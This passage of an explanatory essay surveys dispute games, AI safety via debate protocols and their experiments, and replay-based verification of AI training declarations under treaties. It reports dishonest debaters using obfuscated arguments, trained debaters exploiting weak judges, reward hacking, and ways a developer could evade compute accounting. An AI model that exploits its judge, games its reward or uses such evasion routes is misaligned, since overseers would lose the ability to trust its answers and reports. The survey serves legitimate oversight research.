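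BOB's bond is 0.5 ether, or roughly $1,360, and proving one interval of six blocks costs about $2. If BOB burned half of each bond, the attacker would lose about $340 for each dollar the challenger spent, well above the hundredfold advantage they call the bare minimum. With 400 times as many transactions, the attacker would lose less than a dollar for each dollar the challenger spent. They say a bond of $26,000 would restore the hundredfold advantage, but this seems to count only one block per interval. Counting all six would raise the bond to about $158,000. Their objection is therefore strong for very fast rollups and for designs that pay out the whole bond, but weaker for a slow rollup that burns half.

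In machine learning, an interval could be one training step. If proving a step costs 300 times as much as running it, proving that one of the company's 1,000 steps was false would cost $300. This is more than the $111 a provider spends on reruns in a Verde dispute, but the parties would not have to wait through rounds.

### Trusted hardware with disputes as a fallback

Chan and colleagues rely first on trusted hardware. An H100 GPU in confidential mode runs the model about 15% slower than usual and signs a statement linking the answer to the program. The customer can accept the answer in under a second. Because attackers have broken the protections on earlier chips, the protocol also lets anyone who reruns the job dispute the answer, and a smart contract occasionally requires a zero-knowledge proof.

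They propose such random proofs for up to 1% of cases and say that this keeps 99% of the normal throughput. But if a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as an answer, proving 1% of all answers would multiply the total computation by 11. Their procedure takes less because it selects 1% of batches and proves one answer from each. With 1,000 answers per batch, the proofs add only 1% to the computation, but a single false answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected for proof.

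A provider that used a cheaper model for every answer would face a proof about once in 100 batches, so a moderate bond would deter it. Random proofs alone would deter a provider from falsifying one answer worth $1,000 only if its bond were about $100 million. For such an answer, the customer has to rely on the chip's seal or on a challenger who reruns the job. Chan and colleagues have tested the design only in simulations.

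## From refereed computation to AI safety via debate

Dispute games, audits and validity proofs all check whether a provider ran an agreed program. People also want to know whether an AI system has correctly answered a question such as whether a contract protects a company or a plan is safe, where no program defines the right answer. A person has to judge the answer, but the system's reasoning may be too long or difficult to follow.

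Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems for such questions by making them argue against each other:

1. Two AI systems get the same question and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. In Irving and colleagues' example of a debate, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it until only a point that the judge can settle remains, so the judge never hears about beaches or the weather. The proposal rests on the claim that refuting a lie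 is easier than telling one, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

### The same game with a human referee

A debate about prime numbers shows how close AI safety via debate is to bisection. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime.

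1. Alice has to split her total. She says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second half.
2. She says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second half again.
3. She says there is one in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob disputes 14 and 15.
4. She says that 15 is the prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Counting the primes below 2ⁿ by repeatedly halving the range takes n rounds, while testing every number takes 2ⁿ tests. Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to the steps of a deterministic simulation.

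Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play leads to the right answer. Feige and colleagues had found the same limit for their refereed games. A judge who answers alone can settle only the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. If one system supplies evidence for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. Each further turn can extend the class, which reaches PSPACE when the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that training makes them play optimally, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

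The parts of the two games correspond as follows:

| | Dispute game | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Provider and challenger | Two AI systems |
| Judge | Client or smart contract | A person, or a model that predicts the person's verdict |
| What binds a party | State hash | Earlier statements and cross-examination |
| Narrowing | Bisection of the steps | An argument about one disputed subclaim at a time |
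| Last check | Executing one step | Human judgement of one claim |
| Penalty | Lost bond | Lower training reward |

A hash commits a provider to its claim more firmly than words commit a debater, because a debater can reinterpret its words. Suppose Alice says early on that a drug is safe. If Bob cites harm to children, she can say she meant adults, and if he cites an overdose, she can say she meant normal doses. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe a remedy called cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and its opponent can later question the copy. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has reached, so it can't choose the meaning that would help the debater. With cross-examination and debaters that have unlimited computing power, the judge can settle every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose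 solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

### Where the analogy fails

In Verde, the client fixes the computation graph, so a provider that skips a layer loses as soon as the referee looks up the operator. A debate has no fixed graph, because the debater who defends an answer also chooses how to break it into parts. The parts can all be true and still be misleading together. Barnes and Christiano therefore let debaters argue about whether the parts support the conclusion.

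Many claims are also only probable. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge awards the win to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Over many such claims, the dishonest debater then loses more on the 2% that turn out false than they gain on the rest.

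A human judge also makes mistakes that a processor doesn't. In the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single point to rule for the honest side, a requirement they call probably unreasonable.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows that more checks don't necessarily help when a fallible person checks the claims of one AI system. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail by mistake. Suppose a conference schedule has 1,000 requirements and breaks one. An organiser who checks requirements at random needs 950 checks for a 95% chance of finding the broken one. If the organiser wrongly fails one in 1,000 of the requirements that are met, a schedule that meets them all passes 950 checks only 39% of the time. In a debate,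 a rival who knows which requirement is broken can point to it, so the organiser needs only one check.

### Obfuscated arguments

An honest challenger in a dispute game has run every step, so it can always find where the provider's run differs from its own. But an honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call an argument that exploits this an obfuscated argument.

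Their simplest example is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and gives two reasons:

- It has no factor below X.
- It has no factor above X.

At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If it guesses a range, the dishonest debater divides that range again, and the honest debater has to guess again. At the end, the judge checks a small range and almost certainly finds no factor in it.

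The honest debater can present its own proof that the test works, but the dishonest one can reply that this proof, too, must contain an error somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument whose steps each hold up when checked. Barnes and Christiano think this particular trick would probably fail, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes.

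They were more worried by their debates between people about physics problems, where they could build such arguments for every question they studied. To build one, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After many repetitions, the debater has enough false claims to support almost anything, and an equally good opponent can't say which claims are false.

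Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters' computing power is limited, the judge can trust only arguments that the debaters can check. This shrinks the set of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems with short proofs that a computer can check quickly with the help of random numbers. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions don't have arguments that are short or robust enough.

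### Doubly-efficient debate

One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, design debates in which the honest side needs little more computing than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The main protocol works as follows:

1. Debater A carries out the task step by step. Where a step needs human judgement, A states the probability that a person would say yes.
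2. The two debaters draw the answer at random with that probability. Each gets a random number from a copy of the other, and they combine the two numbers so that neither can rig the draw.
3. Debater B can stop at any step and dispute A's probability.
4. The judge puts that one question to many people. A wins if their answers are close enough to its probability, and otherwise B wins.

Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding those with clear flaws. A excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a flaw in it. If B objects, human raters look only at that study.

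The theorem requires that small errors in the judgements don't add up to a large error in the answer. A task is K-Lipschitz if, for any two sets of judges,

|P(answer is yes with the first judges) − P(answer is yes with the second)| < K × (largest difference between them on any question)

If a plan goes ahead only when 100 separate judgements are all yes, lowering each judgement's probability of yes from 100% to 99% lowers the chance of approval from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 63. If approval depends on just one of the 100 judgements, picked at random, K is about 1.

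For a K-Lipschitz task of T steps, the correct side wins with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can raise. The honest debater's work grows as K²·T·log T. The number of human judgements grows as K², however long the task is, so the savings disappear when K reaches the square root of T.

The number of judgements is constant, but it isn't small. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question even if K is 1. (A version that the researchers checked with the Lean proof assistant uses different constants, and a tighter proof might need far fewer.)

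This protocol most closely resembles refereed delegation, with human answers replacing some processor steps. It avoids obfuscation because A must show every step and B can examine all of them. It therefore can't settle questions whose full justification is too long to write down.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that unfold one part at a time, but doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks the question into q subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In each round before the last, the protocol checks Bob's new probabilities against his previous estimate, and Alice gains if they are inconsistent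 in the direction she predicted. After the last round, a human judges who was right.

Suppose Alice claims that the 617-digit number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob says that exactly one of these ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% probability of being true. This is consistent with his first estimate that the number isn't prime. Alice picks a range and divides it into ten again, and Bob now gives each smaller range a 99% chance of having no factor. If Alice can't locate the factor, she can only bet that 99% is too low. In 100 such bets, on average, she gains one point 99 times and loses 99 points once, so her expected gain is zero.

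Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. If Alice has a sound argument with 100 steps, he can say that one of them is wrong and give each a 99% chance of being right. Each estimate is only one percentage point off, but his conclusion is completely wrong. The protocol therefore requires ρ-stability, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε.

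Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. If two of the eight, picked at random, turn out to be wrong, only six remain, which is not a majority. Each of the eight is then wrong with probability 1/4, while the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all 12 studies to be right, one random error is enough to break it, and ρ is 12. A neural network's computation is like the second case, since one wrong step can make the result wrong. Dispute games don't need stability because an honest challenger can find the wrong step.

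If the debate has d rounds, the main theorem makes two promises:

- If Alice knows the answers and her way of breaking up the question is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that holds her average to (her share of right answers)/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error.

Lying therefore lowers Alice's reward. A second theorem shows that at equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε measures how often the conditions fail and how far play is from optimal. Stability matters only for the first promise. Without it, the protocol may reject a true claim, but Alice still can't gain by lying. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so any particular debate may still reach the wrong verdict.

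Stable arguments give a stronger training signal. With 12 subclaims per round and five rounds, picking subclaims at random would find a single flaw in about one of every 249,000 debates. Under the theorem, with ρ = 4, it takes on the order of 1,000 debates. But the proof's bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round, and this factor is about 69 billion for 12 subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant, and it is unclear how much of the gain remains with only two or three subclaims per round.

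An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the probability of each subclaim on its own, as in the drug example. It reports no experiments.

### Refereed learning

Canetti and colleagues' method for deciding which of two models is more accurate falls between refereed computation and debate, because the right answers can't be found by rerunning a program but can be tested exactly. In their example, two models predict how proteins interact, and finding the truth for one protein takes an expensive laboratory experiment.

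Inputs on which the models agree don't affect the comparison, because both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the models differ on only 100 of a million proteins. A researcher working alone would need to sample about 10,000 proteins at random to find one of those 100. In refereed learning, two provers, at least one of them honest, help the researcher sample at random from those 100. The method of halving disputed sums keeps a dishonest prover from skewing the sample.

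Both provers then report what they claim is the true result for each sampled protein. The first time they differ, the researcher runs one experiment to find out which prover was wrong and uses the other's answers from then on. With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, for any ε above zero. This guarantee holds when answers are either right or wrong and every input is equally likely. For other measures of error, the factor rises to 3 + ε.

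The researcher needs only one experiment, but in the worst case the number of inputs the honest prover has to examine grows exponentially with input length. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about hard problems, no general protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid exponential work. Provers who already know something about the models can sometimes do much less work.

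### What experiments with judges have found

In the first experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues used a weak image classifier to judge debates about handwritten digits. Two AI debaters revealed pixels of an image that the judge couldn't otherwise see. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments, which used text. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote a document that the judge couldn't read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

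Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Consultancy is easy to beat because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and in earlier work stronger consultants made judges less accurate.

Two recent studies measured what people believed before and after a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a wrong general belief about the topic.

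| Study and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| The same, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| The same, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| The same, debate with a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies and consultancy did not. But the judges in Carro and colleagues' debate group started well below chance (50%) and ended less than eight points above it. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

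Results for model judges in the same study were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Unlike in most debate experiments, neither debater had to defend an answer it had not chosen. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In the other two, debate did no better than consultancy.

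Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. With only five pairings, this pattern is plausible but not established. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about narrowing, which gives the theorems their power.

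Adversarial argument may also not be the best format for very weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two models work through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 points but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

Most of these experiments use models that are already trained, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Carro and colleagues cite two training studies from 2026. One found that training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The other found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended.

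Theoretical work suggests that a varied jury would be harder to exploit than a single judge. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting worked best for human judges, but no form of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, even with more judges.

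## Could dispute games verify AI agreements and compute reports?

Governments may also need to check a computation that someone else ran. Many proposed rules on AI limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, because models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. A company would declare its runs to a regulator, or a state would declare them to the other parties to a treaty. The recipient needs to know whether the declared program produced the declared model, how many operations it took, and whether the developer did other large runs without declaring them.

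*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four would ban training runs above a fixed size, which is between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations depending on the proposal.

### Checking declarations by rerunning them

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that much of the later work draws on. It works as follows:

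1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each AI chip hashes the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and stores the hash.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints, and gives the inspectors hashes of it.
3. The inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each one, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
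4. The developer opens the transcript inside a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster reruns a few stretches between neighbouring checkpoints and checks that the results are close to the declared ones.

The chip hashes link the declaration to what the hardware did. A transcript alone shows only that a certain program produces certain weights, and the developer might also have run something else.

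*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes the same kind of partial rerun in a broader plan with six largely independent ways of checking, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. The inspectors could work for a government or for a third party like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include rerunning declared workloads and four include cryptographic proofs of training.

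These schemes rely on an inspector who checks samples, without a rival provider. Shavit comes closest to a dispute game in a footnote, which suggests that inspectors could ask the developer to recompute finer checkpoints within a stretch of training, using its own machines. Koopmanschap and Barten list challenge inspections in six of the proposals, but these are site visits and leave open how signatories would settle a dispute.

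### A dispute between two states

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations. State A declares a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations that trained a model with 100 billion parameters in 100,000 steps. Training commonly runs at half of a chip's peak speed, according to Baker and colleagues. At that rate, the run would take 100 days on about 2,100 of NVIDIA's H100 chips.

Before the run, A commits to the starting weights, the settings and the order of the data. It hashes the training state after every step and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each checkpoint takes 1.2 terabytes, so together they take about 121 terabytes.

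State B suspects that A secretly added data on breaking into computer systems, which the treaty forbids. It reruns the declared program on the declared data and compares hashes:

1. The two lists match up to step 40,617 and differ at step 40,618.
2. Neither state saved its full state at that point, so both reload the checkpoint for step 40,000 and rerun the 617 steps after it. On A's cluster this takes about 15 hours.
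3. Both deliver the state after step 40,617 to a neutral facility, which checks it against the hash that both accept.
4. The facility replays step 40,618 with the examples that A committed to. With 64 H100s, this takes about 47 minutes.
5. The result has B's hash, so A's declaration is false.

The facility has done a hundred-thousandth of the run's work. The states could continue narrowing the dispute to a single operator, as Verde does, but a facility with a few dozen chips doesn't need this.

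### What the challenger would need

B could find the difference only because it had A's starting weights and all of A's training data. It also needed a cluster like A's for 100 days, and the treaty would require B to declare its rerun as a large training run. If B started after A finished, the verdict would come more than three months later.

A would be unlikely to agree to any of this, because a faithful rerun gives B a copy of A's model. Shavit expects developers to refuse to give even inspectors direct access to their data and weights. This is why the governance proposals have a neutral cluster replay a sample of the run. If the cluster replays 10 of the 100 stretches between checkpoints, it does a tenth of the run's computation and B never sees the data, but it might miss a change confined to a few steps.

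The trusted cluster has to satisfy both the inspectors and the developer, who distrust each other. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and operate the computers, and the developer controls what leaves the building. The developer can check that only a small amount of information gets out, such as a verdict on whether the run complied.

The cluster may still need the developer's type of chip to reproduce the run. If the chip comes from the developer's country, the inspectors may fear a hidden flaw that makes false results pass. They could avoid the chip by emulating it on other hardware, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip. Emulating the disputed step would then cost a tenth as much as the whole run. Narrowing the dispute to one operator would help. If the step had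 10,000 operators of equal size, emulating one of them would cost about as much as an ordinary training step.

A dispute game may therefore be most useful after a sampled replay has failed. The developer could blame the mismatch on its chips rounding differently, and inspectors would have to decide whether to believe it. Narrowing the disagreement to one operator would make it small enough for both sides to check on hardware they trust. This works only if honest machines agree exactly, which nobody has shown for a cluster of thousands of GPUs (Open-1B used 48). Shavit assumed in 2023 that hardware noise would make even honest reruns diverge, and proposed accepting differences within a tolerance.

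Bonds would also do little to deter a state. A secret model could be worth more to A than any deposit it would agree to make, and A might refuse to pay a penalty after losing. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including sanctions, export controls, withdrawing security guarantees and ending one's own compliance. If the evidence is ambiguous, the inspectors could ask for clarification, then investigate more closely or demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, much as a party in a dispute game loses when it misses a deadline.

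The verifier's dilemma is less of a problem for treaties than for commercial markets. A state would lose a great deal if a rival trained a forbidden model unnoticed, so it would pay for inspections even if they rarely found anything.

### When the replay matches but the declaration misleads

The proof that an honest challenger wins assumes that both parties run an agreed program. When a company orders a training run from a data centre, the company chooses the program, so the provider can't design it to deceive. Under a treaty, the developer whose honesty is in question writes the program.

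A dishonest developer could train a forbidden model in secret, encode its weights in a file and declare the file as training data. The declared code would then copy the weights out of the file instead of learning anything. Every replay would reproduce the declared result exactly, so a referee would rule for the developer.

To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors accept only code structured like ordinary training. The code would have to compute a gradient from a batch of data and change the weights only by a simple function of the current and earlier gradients. Inspectors could check each gradient with their own backward pass. They could also test whether each checkpoint fits its most recent training examples unusually well, as a model in training should. These checks are heuristic, and somebody may find a way around them.

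A developer could also split a run. If A trained one model with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, it could declare two runs of 9 × 10²⁴, the second starting from "initial" weights that were the result of the first. Both declarations would survive any dispute, although the actual run was nearly twice the legal size. Shavit proposes that every run start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed. The second declaration would then fail, since nobody could find a seed that gives the weights of a trained model.

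Committing to the data before training makes other fakes harder, because the developer doesn't yet know which weights the chips will record. But in some forms of reinforcement learning, the model generates its training data during training, so the developer can't commit to it in advance.

Replay shows which data and settings produced the weights, so inspectors can test the right model in the trusted cluster, but it can't show that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues treat safety testing as a separate task and warn that a limit on operations or a test score may not capture the harm a rule is meant to prevent. Once a dangerous model exists, anyone who has the weights can copy them undetectably.

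### Counting the computing that nobody declared

Even if a developer's declarations are all accurate, its chips may also have done undeclared work. Compute accounting is meant to rule this out by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done in the same period. If the two nearly match, too little capacity is left for a large secret run.

The comparison depends on how efficiently the chips run. One of Baker and colleagues' formulas converts declared operations into chip time:

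chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s and the inspectors assume 50% utilisation, but the state's engineers secretly reach 60%. They finish the declared work in five sixths of the time the formula allows. Over 100 days, the spare sixth of the time is enough for about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eight times the limit in the treaty between A and B.

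Inspectors could protect themselves by assuming high utilisation, but then honest developers with slower software could not account for all their chips. Baker and colleagues suggest helping these developers improve their software. They conclude that monitoring devices outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing.

Training also repeats work, since chips often calculate the same intermediate results twice to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations that actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵. To an inspector counting the chips' operations, the legitimate extra work would look like an undeclared run of 5 × 10²⁴.

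A dishonest developer could also exaggerate the compute its declared work needs by adding useless calculations to the code, skipping them, and using the chips for something secret. A replay that compares only the final weights would not detect this. Verde's records would make this cheating harder, because they include a hash of every operator's output, even the useless ones. The developer would have to calculate those outputs or risk a mismatch, unless it could get the same numbers with less compute.

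Physical measurements can help with the count. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes using a power meter outside the chips to detect training hidden in a declared inference workload from the regular rhythm of training steps. Over a long run, the test caught most attempts at concealment within a day. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the overall level of power consumption cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

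*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would hash all traffic into and out of a data centre. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility replay the computation. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. The device wouldn't stop a secret computation, but it would make it hard to get the results out over the network. The design assumes that inspectors also monitor the building to ensure that there is no other cable or radio link.

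Shavit's inspections of individual chips would cover training runs that a state doesn't declare, as long as the inspectors know where the chips are. The number of inspections depends on the size of the run they want to catch, because a larger run uses more chips or uses them for longer. For a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, Shavit calculates:

| Operations in the run | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, owner with 10 million H100s |
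|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the legal size, because a chip hash from the first half of such a run doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors could make up for this by halving the limit they test for. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

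None of these methods works on a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They expect that many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million. Satellites can usually find a site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment. But if a state deliberately hides a site, satellites can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

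At half of peak speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 23 days for 10²⁵ operations. State A could therefore declare its run truthfully and win every dispute about it while training a forbidden model elsewhere. Better replay doesn't help, and stricter limits make the problem worse because smaller sites can break them. Koopmanschap and Barten see more promise in tracking new chips from the factory, since only a few companies can make them. States would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement.

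### From proposals to practice

It is unclear whether any law, accord or pilot in force in late 2026 checks declarations by rerunning the declared computation. The regulations that Cankaya and colleagues mention, including those of China and the European Union, cover acceptable uses, transparency and testing. Their device is still a design, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

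In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or properly tested, and called for pilot programmes. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring known chips as unfinished. Shavit suggested that, as a first step, companies could publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs and help each other verify them, which would not require a treaty. This would test the replay procedure, though a company could still leave out any run it wanted to hide.
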